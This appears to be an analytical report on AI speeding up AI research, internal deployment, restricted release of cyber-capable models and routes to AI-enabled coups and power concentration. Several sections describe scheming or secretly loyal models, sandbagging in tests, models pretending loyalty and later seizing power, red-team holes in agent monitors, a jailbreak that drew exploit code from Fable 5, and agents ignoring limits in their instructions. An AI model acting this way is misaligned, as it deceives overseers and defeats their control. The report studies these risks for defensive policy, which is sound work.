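Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The company reaches that point in under two years in the top row and in more than eight years in the bottom row. If *r* stayed at 1.25 forever, the company would pass through infinitely many doublings within 31 months. That is impossible, so *r* has to fall at some point, but it is unclear how much progress would happen first.

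METR's finding doesn't establish the value of *r*, because better tools could double the pace of research once and then have no further effect. But METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which is some evidence for a high *r*. Similarly, in the interview that thezvi summarises, Christiano says the pace roughly doubled even though diminishing returns and shortages of computing power were already slowing it. But that doubling reflects only the obstacles that Anthropic has met so far.

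The model also assumes that people do none of the research, which is far from true today. If people must do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck. A company could remove that bottleneck by letting AI review the code as well, but it would lose a safeguard.

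Computing power may be a harder limit. The model treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and twice as many of them would have to share the same chips. Hinton and colleagues write that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns might prevent an explosion of progress. AISI adds that new training data is lacking and that current models can't interpret ambiguous results by themselves. METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so this is one of the parts of the report outsiders are least able to judge.

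### What a lead is worth

Rapid progress makes a company powerful only if others progress more slowly. Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 16 times as capable. In general, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's systems 2 to the power *L*/*d* times as capable, where *d* is the number of months capability takes to double.

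The lead in months can grow too. Suppose the leader doubles its pace and the rival doesn't. Over a year, the leader makes two years of progress at the old rate while the rival makes one, so a four-month lead becomes sixteen months. With a doubling time of four months at the old rate, that is again a factor of 16. A company would need to keep its methods to itself to gain this lead, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it thinks its methods are worth keeping secret. McCandlish argues that publishing them would increase the danger by helping everyone go faster. That may well be right, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead and limits what the public can learn about it.

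If AI software becomes 16 times as efficient, 16 times as many copies can run on the same chips, but the software may not be 16 times as good at winning a market or a war. Factories, armies and courts don't speed up just because research does. The leader in software gains political power only if it can turn its lead into something that others need or fear, such as cyber-weapons, before they catch up.

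A company can also lose its lead, because rivals hire each other's staff and a thief who copied the leader's model would gain most of its advantage at once. The prospect of theft makes a lasting monopoly less likely. Christiano thinks the leading companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state, and he worries that this would make a pause harder. A company that stopped work on a dangerous model and then had it stolen would face a competitor with the same model and possibly less caution, which gives the leader a reason to keep going.

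### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, often before any public release, so outsiders may not know that a company has a lead. Charlotte Stix led *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on the risks of internal deployment published in April 2025 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Public debate had concentrated on misuse of AI by hackers and hostile states, but Stix and colleagues argued that a greater danger might arise inside the companies that build it (Spider's Web, *Big Techy zniszczą społeczeństwo. Tak wynika z nowego raportu*, 2025).

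Stix and colleagues observed that companies had released their advances for a decade, so outsiders could see roughly how fast AI was improving and prepare for what came next. If companies instead used their best models to build better ones, progress could accelerate out of public view. Even employees who monitored the research fairly well would struggle to keep up. The researchers described two ways this could end badly. A company could gain unprecedented economic power and become a threat to democracy. Or a scheming system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could use its place in the research process to run hidden projects, gather resources and pass its values on to other systems.

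The evidence cited for scheming was limited. Apollo had found that five of six language models could deceive people and hide their intentions when the test encouraged it. This shows that the models are capable of scheming, but it is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary research work.

The prediction about hidden progress has held up better. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before release, according to AISI, and may never release some of them. METR's investigation covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, a public model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included the unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single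 jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

Testing a model just before release is too late if it has already spent months inside the company. A January 2025 METR piece argues that such testing is not an adequate framework for managing the risks. Several of METR's later projects examine internal safeguards instead. In March 2026, a METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a number of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring systems. These exercises are meant to find such gaps, and companies can repair the ones they know about. But both companies were already relying on these systems while agents did much of their research.

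There is much less evidence for the claim about economic power. Nobody has yet shown that a company gained a commanding position by hiding its internal models. Anthropic gave outsiders access and allowed them to publish an unwelcome conclusion, though it set the terms.

### Handing over the research

Human supervision becomes harder as the amount of research grows. AISI warns that partial automation is enough to cause trouble, because if AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check the work. Any errors those systems missed could then affect the next generation of models. Dawn Song, a computer scientist and Meta's vice-president for AI research, believes that AI is already needed to monitor agents, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). The September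 paper, which Song signed with Hinton, adds that people who withdraw from the research could lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

Some researchers want AI to do part of the safety work, because safety will fall behind if AI speeds up everything except safety research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes the fear that humanity would otherwise be "left in the dust", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at this research and that people trust to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning a system smarter than people. But someone must first establish that the model deserves this trust, which is difficult because a scheming model would have a strong reason to produce safety research that looks sound.

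According to thezvi, Apollo warned in late 2026 about companies handing all their research over to AI, and called on governments to quickly get a much better view of the process through reports on how much of the research cycle companies have automated. No major company openly defends a complete handover. Amodei has written that Anthropic does not think it would be safe to let Claude develop one frontier model after another by itself, "without meaningful human supervision or understanding", and that society may want limits on such work. But "meaningful" is hard to define. A person who approves a research plan she can't evaluate isn't meaningfully supervising it, and a company under pressure from rivals could reach that stage gradually without deciding to.

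Hinton and colleagues ask for similar information in more detail. They propose auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, how companies divide their research spending, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. The share of research that AI does depends heavily on definitions, as Anthropic's 26% does, and companies could adjust the definitions to suit themselves, so the auditors would matter as much as the reports. The information about decisions is probably the most useful for judging how concentrated power is, because the amount of automation doesn't show how many people decide what to build. That could still be a hundred people at a company that automates nearly all its experiments, or one executive and a model at a company that automates far fewer.

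## Restricted release of models with cyber-attack skills: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A company that builds a model capable of breaking into computer networks has to decide who may use it. If it sells the model to everyone, criminals and hostile states will be among the users, but restricting it gives a few organisations a means of defence, and possibly of attack, that nobody else has. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra in September. In June, the US government intervened in Anthropic's release of a related model, Claude Fable 5.

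### What Mythos Preview can do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Every major operating system and web browser had some of them. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. The developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg have fixed these two, which is good evidence that they were real, but outsiders can't check the total as easily.

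AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes independent tests of the model, including The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

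*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The rise from three to six could be chance, since there were only ten attempts each time. The new version's result on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, is better evidence of improvement, because it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had succeeded.

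Both simulations were easier than a real attack. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending the machines, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Project Glasswing

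Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. It set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations the model for defensive work, so that they could find and fix flaws before other companies' models reached the same level. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

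In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on the code of any one of them could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

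These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic wrote and applied them itself, after consulting its partners and the US government. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Two of the original partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so their competitors outside the programme risked falling behind however good their work was. Axios also points out that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly.

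At first, partners also had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic says the partners had asked for this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. But a small bank may run the same software as JPMorganChase, and it can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. Quartz (2026) reports that in May, under pressure from members of Congress, Anthropic began to let partners share findings with regulators, other companies and the public. Partners must still allow time for repairs before they publish details.

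### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had started with wider access. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, by April it was offering a model with fewer restrictions to what it called thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and it required higher levels of verification for more powerful features.

OpenAI became more cautious with Astra. On 1 September it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, a set of risk thresholds. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the rating. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind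 of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it escaped a browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. These results go beyond AISI's test of Mythos Preview because the targets were well protected, but OpenAI ran the assessment itself.

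OpenAI planned three levels of access. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber skills first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme, while everyone else would get a version with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of success, about eight attempts would give an attacker an even chance of getting through. But separate systems also block requests, and OpenAI applies tighter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

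### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Anthropic switched off both forms three days later.

The US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from the two models, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic then suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

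Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The government was concerned about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that several weaker models, including competitors' products, could do the same. If so, the jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw this model in particular. But this account comes from the company that lost sales, and the government may have worried about what else a jailbreak could make the model do.

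*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported trick in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. OpenAI, too, at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

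Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, but it had to stop selling its model within a week of the government's objection. The company agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In June, however, the government used only a letter, and officials had the final say over which foreigners could use the strongest defensive tool available. A country that relies on such a tool to protect its power grid would therefore depend on both an American company and the American government.

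### How exclusive access could help to disrupt a state

Disabling a country's payment systems, power grid and military communications at the same time would normally take many skilled people. If a model did most of the hacking, a much smaller group could do it, and fewer people might refuse to take part. The group could also wait until the state was weak, for example just after a disputed election. Some people who study AI-enabled coups therefore consider restricted models dangerous in themselves.

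The test results support part of this argument. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Mythos Preview's prices. A small group could afford that, but might not be able to get access to the model. The evidence is much weaker for systems with active defenders, which presumably include the most important ones. Disruption also doesn't by itself give attackers control, since a blackout might keep a parliament from meeting but wouldn't make soldiers obey whoever caused it.

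Choosing outside partners carefully does little to stop an AI company's senior staff, or officials who can give the company orders, and both groups are well placed to misuse its models. A plotter at a partner company would risk discovery, because Anthropic keeps records of how customers use Mythos models, by default for 30 days. Senior staff would have an easier time, since they may be able to switch off both the safeguards and the monitoring. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, though it did so for ordinary reasons.

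### Whether defenders gain enough, and how quickly others catch up

Supporters of restricted release can reply that defenders get the model first. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that models find. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security groups concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers using AI will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

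If defenders fixed 95% of 10,000 flaws, 500 would remain. Most of those would be useless against a given target, but an attacker may need only one that works.

Another reply is that no group keeps such a skill to itself for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a close competitor to Mythos Preview by mid-May. Open-weight models take longer to catch up. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on general capability, according to Epoch AI. For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

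These lags give a rough date by which an open-weight model should have matched the Mythos Preview of April 2026.

| Measurement | Lag | Expected match |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | August 2026 |
| Cyber tasks, two models (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |

The true date could be later, because Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large advance. In February, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's lag figure also excludes the time a company spends using a model internally, because it is measured from one public release to another.

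Even so, the numbers are evidence against a lasting monopoly on any one model. A temporary lead could still be dangerous if someone used it at once. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, and four months is about twelve times as long. An attacker could also install hidden ways back into a network during those months and keep them after everyone else had caught up.

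The leading companies' models also keep improving. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, open-weight models that lag by 4 to 7 months stay at between about a third and just over half of the leaders' level, even as they catch up with older models. Computing power adds to the advantage. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a group that can afford to run the model for longer can get better results than another group with the same model.

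Wider access to these skills ends one group's exclusive advantage, but it also gives many more small groups the means to attack, which is the danger that restriction was meant to reduce. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt open-weight models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. Users can also remove the safeguards, and no developer can see what they do with the model. A small group planning to disrupt a state would no longer need to infiltrate an AI company or pass its checks.

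### Access by December 2026

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way around the dilemma that the company tried in August. Customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they couldn't give the model instructions directly. This spreads much of the defensive benefit without handing out a general hacking tool. The list would still help an attacker who had a copy of someone else's code, so the method depends on customers scanning only what they own.

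Since October, security workers have been able to apply for direct access at three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules as they stood in early December.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
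| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

All three levels include the newest Mythos models, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. About 50 organisations had access to this kind of model in April, and now an independent researcher with identity documents and a paid subscription can apply for it. The price has also fallen, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

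In Anthropic's own cyber tests, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored higher than Mythos 5.1, a model that only vetted organisations could use. Restricting a separate model therefore matters less than it did, and access to the most dangerous skills depends more on which safeguards Anthropic relaxes for which customers.

The programme is much broader than Glasswing was, but Anthropic still runs it. In April the company had suggested that such work might eventually belong with an independent body. In December it could still narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it saw activity that broke its policies. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need that level, but a foreign company that wants to test its country's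 power grid against the most serious attacks may have to let American officials examine its application.

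## The AI-enabled coups report and the estimates built on it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The report comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Davidson and his co-authors think the greatest danger comes from the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. Senior staff at an AI company may be able to switch off both the safeguards on its models and the monitoring, and the report considers what they could do with much stronger models than today's.

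Hadshar and others have since described how power could centralise without a coup, and in November 2026 Forethought's newsletter published probabilities for the main routes.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to obey, so some power stays spread across society even where no constitution protects it. Forethought adds that militaries in mature democracies rarely even attempt coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

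Work on failing autocracies supports this premise. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* examines thousands of groups whose compliance keeps dictatorships in power, such as businesses, unions, security forces and faith groups. It estimates that opponents who use only lawsuits, legislation and elections have about a 7.5% chance of stopping a democracy's decline. With a broad civil resistance movement, the chance rises to about 53%. Some of that gap may exist because large movements form where a government is already weak, but it is wide enough to suggest that rulers depend on ordinary people's cooperation.

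People who know about a plot can also expose it. Suppose each participant independently has a 5% chance of doing so. Fifty participants would keep the secret about 8% of the time (0.95 to the power 50), and five would keep it about 77% of the time. A plot with 14 members would be more likely than not to come out. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows how much a plotter would gain by replacing most of his helpers with machines.

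He gains this only if the AIs don't report the plot. Copies of the same model may also react in much the same way, so their decisions aren't independent. If the model has a 5% chance of reporting the plot and all the copies behave identically, the risk of exposure stays at 5% whether he uses five copies or five thousand. But if the model reliably reports plots, every copy would report him. How a single model is trained could therefore matter as much as the consciences of thousands of soldiers.

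The report concerns AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025. The systems it considers surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and public administration, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such systems, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The number would fall in proportion if the systems were less efficient.

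### Workforces loyal to one leader

A leader has to win over human employees, but he could have an AI workforce trained to obey him alone. Forethought does not expect this by default, since the public and other officials would press for systems that follow the law, but it describes scenarios in which it might happen anyway.

In one scenario, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first if the two conflict, so some of the robots will carry out illegal orders. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will later help build a hidden loyalty into the next model if the chief executive asks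 for it and no law forbids it.

Better instructions would help, but they are hard to write. A head of state has authority over the armed forces, and in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may disagree about what is legal. Robots that refused every doubtful order could paralyse an army in wartime, while robots that always deferred to the president would offer no protection against a coup he led. Human soldiers face this problem too, but they don't all resolve it the same way, which makes it harder for a plotter to count on them.

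### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The institution using the system sees it do its job properly until serving that person or group requires something else. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the most likely source, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also be responsible.

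The report describes how such a loyalty could spread. A chief executive replaces the people who build models with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor. Eventually the armed forces buy a system descended from these models. Even if they inspect it carefully, secretly loyal systems inside the company could already have worked hard to help it pass.

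Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their true aims until they can act on them, but research has not established that models can hide their aims from a capable inspector. Forethought judged in 2025 that the deception people could train into models was still basic and easy to discover. Adding a secret loyalty to a prominent model also took so much technical work that someone would probably have noticed.

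Better AI could help people both to conceal loyalties and to find them, so it is unclear which side will gain. An inspector would be at a disadvantage with weaker AI than the company's, or without access to the training data or the model's internal workings. Forethought therefore wants companies to give independent auditors that access, and ideally the code and its change history. METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic suggests that companies can give outsiders sensitive data, although METR was measuring the pace of research.

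Plotters would also find it hard to check whether an AI system is loyal. They would be risking their freedom on its obedience, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored limits in their instructions. The risk of disobedience is a real deterrent, but Forethought points out that it works only if plotters can see it. They might trust a system that only pretends to be loyal, and their coup might succeed until the system took power for itself. The deterrent would also weaken as developers got better at making systems obey.

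### Exclusive access to capabilities

A small group would also have an advantage if it alone could use the strongest AI. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. The number of leading AI projects could fall as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, or as a government merges the companies for security reasons. Within each project, leaders could restrict the most dangerous models while keeping unmonitored access for themselves. Once AI did the research, fewer employees would need to use the models.

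The evidence since 2025 is mixed. The report observed that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same three developers as within a few months of one another, so the field is small but hasn't narrowed to one developer. Events inside the companies have been closer to the report's expectations, since they now use their strongest models internally for months and release some only to vetted customers.

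The three risk factors also reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best research systems could build loyalties into AI models that nobody else can detect. The secretly loyal models could then deliberately underperform in tests, so that outsiders underestimate how capable his systems are. A president could ask an AI adviser which military systems would support a coup, and how to get more of them into service.

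### From capability to a seizure of power

Forethought describes four paths to a coup that use military AI, and a more conventional path through existing institutions. The table pairs each path with the safeguard that addresses it most directly.

| Path | How it would work | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Robots obey one leader even when his orders are illegal | Divide command among officers, or require several to approve orders |
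| Secret loyalty | Robots serve someone outside the chain of command | Use AI from several independent developers |
| Hacking | A group with much better cyber skills takes over military systems | Use the best cyber models to secure those systems first |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories produce a private force | Put weapons research and convertible factories under government oversight |
| Conventional coup or backsliding | A leader or faction uses AI to win support and remove checks | Bar partisan use of government AI and share strategic AI widely |

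In the report's hacking scenario, a government centralises AI development on grounds of national security. The president and a few senior officials keep exclusive access to the best cyber capabilities, while the army replaces more of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks many of the robots at once. He disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law and disbands the legislature. One intrusion could reach many robots if AI from a single project had hurriedly designed most of them and reused the same software, because they would share the same weaknesses.

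Armed forces adopt new technology cautiously, and in 2025 human operators were still responsible for ensuring that military AI followed the law. Forethought replies that competition with a rival could force the pace, and that a warning about coups might sound speculative next to the threat of war. Plotters also wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. That is a good reason to start on safeguards before full automation, but it doesn't establish when the danger will begin. If most units still had human soldiers, a president with a few battalions of robots would have to expect resistance.

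A secret build-up avoids this problem because it doesn't require the army to buy anything. In the report's scenario, a company grows rich and automates its factories, then switches them to making small drones when the government tries to break it up. Automation would remove the workers who might reveal the plan. But the factories would still need land, electricity and materials, so the build-up looks harder to hide than a secret loyalty built into software.

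### Backsliding

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coups have since become rarer, and concern has shifted towards leaders who win office legally and then weaken the checks on their power. The gradual removal of these checks by a leader working within the political system is called backsliding.

In the main scenario for this path, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and takes personal control of its best systems. His party uses them to target its messages and wins elections by large margins. He then expands surveillance and prosecutes opponents selectively. He launches a cyber-attack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him.

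Most of these steps have precedents without AI, which makes the path more believable but also harder to attribute to AI. Forethought describes several ways AI could add to the risk. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them against opponents. He could also use AI to replace officials who delay or leak his orders, which would be especially dangerous in bodies that exist to check him, such as electoral commissions. A government that earned most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered, a problem already familiar in states that depend on oil revenue.

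AI could also help defend democracy. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario and a bad one. In the good one, citizens could have AI agents compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with her earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would make lying riskier for politicians while elections still decide who governs. It would do less for a newspaper editor facing a politically motivated tax investigation, because she already knows what is happening to her.

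### Who could enforce the safeguards

The proposed rules would go into contracts, laws and model specifications (documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave). They would require AI systems to refuse to take part in coups, get around a company's security or insert secret loyalties. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens and should have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI.

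An AI system can refuse to help with a coup only if it recognises that it is being asked to. Much of the work that leads to a coup resembles lobbying, legal advice or ordinary security testing, and a single conversation may look harmless, so companies would have to keep records and review patterns of use over time. They would also have to protect models from their own executives. They could divide development between teams, have several people review all code, and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places to reveal later tampering.

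Sharing capabilities reduces the risk of a coup but may help terrorists or hostile states. For cyber capabilities, Forethought recommends giving access first to those who secure critical systems and later to others. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed roughly this order. But Forethought also wants several parties to monitor how defenders use these models, in case someone exploits the flaws they find instead of fixing them.

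A powerful leader could remove such safeguards. The report replies that removing some of them requires another party's consent, since a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. That protection looks weaker after June 2026, when a letter from the US government was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A more persuasive reply is that many people who would seize power if it were easy may never plan for it, and safeguards could keep the opportunity from arising.

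Forethought argues against merging all frontier AI into one national project unless other dangers make this necessary, because rules that depend on one developer's honesty need a second developer who can check them. If one project were far ahead, outsiders couldn't evaluate its systems properly, and its own auditing tools might share any hidden loyalty in those systems. But a merger could also reduce racing between companies and improve security against theft.

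### Centralisation without a coup

A country could keep its elections and still end up under the control of very few people. Rose Hadshar gives an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and they are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile a small group, rather than the winning candidate, decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe.

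*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) begins by describing how widely power is still spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, though almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Hadshar's summary, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, explains how automation could concentrate power by reducing the value of human labour, letting small groups command large AI workforces and giving one developer a huge lead.

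These changes could come from ordinary commercial decisions, but some people would still end up in charge. By contrast, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity as a whole could lose influence without any coordinated attempt to take power. According to Qureshi, who conducted the interview, Hadshar favours AI tools that help people understand what is happening, and access to the best systems for several branches of government. Shared access would let a legislature examine an executive's plans with equally good advice, but it wouldn't help much if one company supplied both branches and had made its systems loyal to itself.

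In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions that distinguish extreme centralisation from the familiar power of rich companies and strong presidents. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

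By this standard, a large market share isn't enough. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These firms could use their position to gain power, but governments can still regulate them and customers can still vote. A president who uses AI surveillance for five years and then loses office meets the first condition, and perhaps the second within one country, but not the third.

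Entrenchment is the hardest condition to judge in advance. Dictators have lost power when their allies turned on them, rivals overtook them or they died. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could weaken each of these limits. Loyal systems could replace the allies, a lead in AI could keep rivals behind, and systems that embody the ruler's values could outlast him. They call Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War a warning of how such risks could become real. Their framework sets out three conditions that someone would have to establish, but provides no evidence that any of them is likely.

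Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion in the essay that launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team in September 2026. He says the views in it are only his own. He argues that states have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could replace all three. People could then lose their influence even if they kept voting.

Ball's remedy is a balance of power, which he says is different from spreading power as widely as possible. He thinks power would be too widely spread if any individual could easily harm millions of people, and too concentrated if one or a few companies controlled the economy. He wants individuals to have broad access to AI, collective controls on only a small class of serious risks, and a way to trace high-stakes actions by AI systems to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to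 be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, and admits that his principles are in tension.

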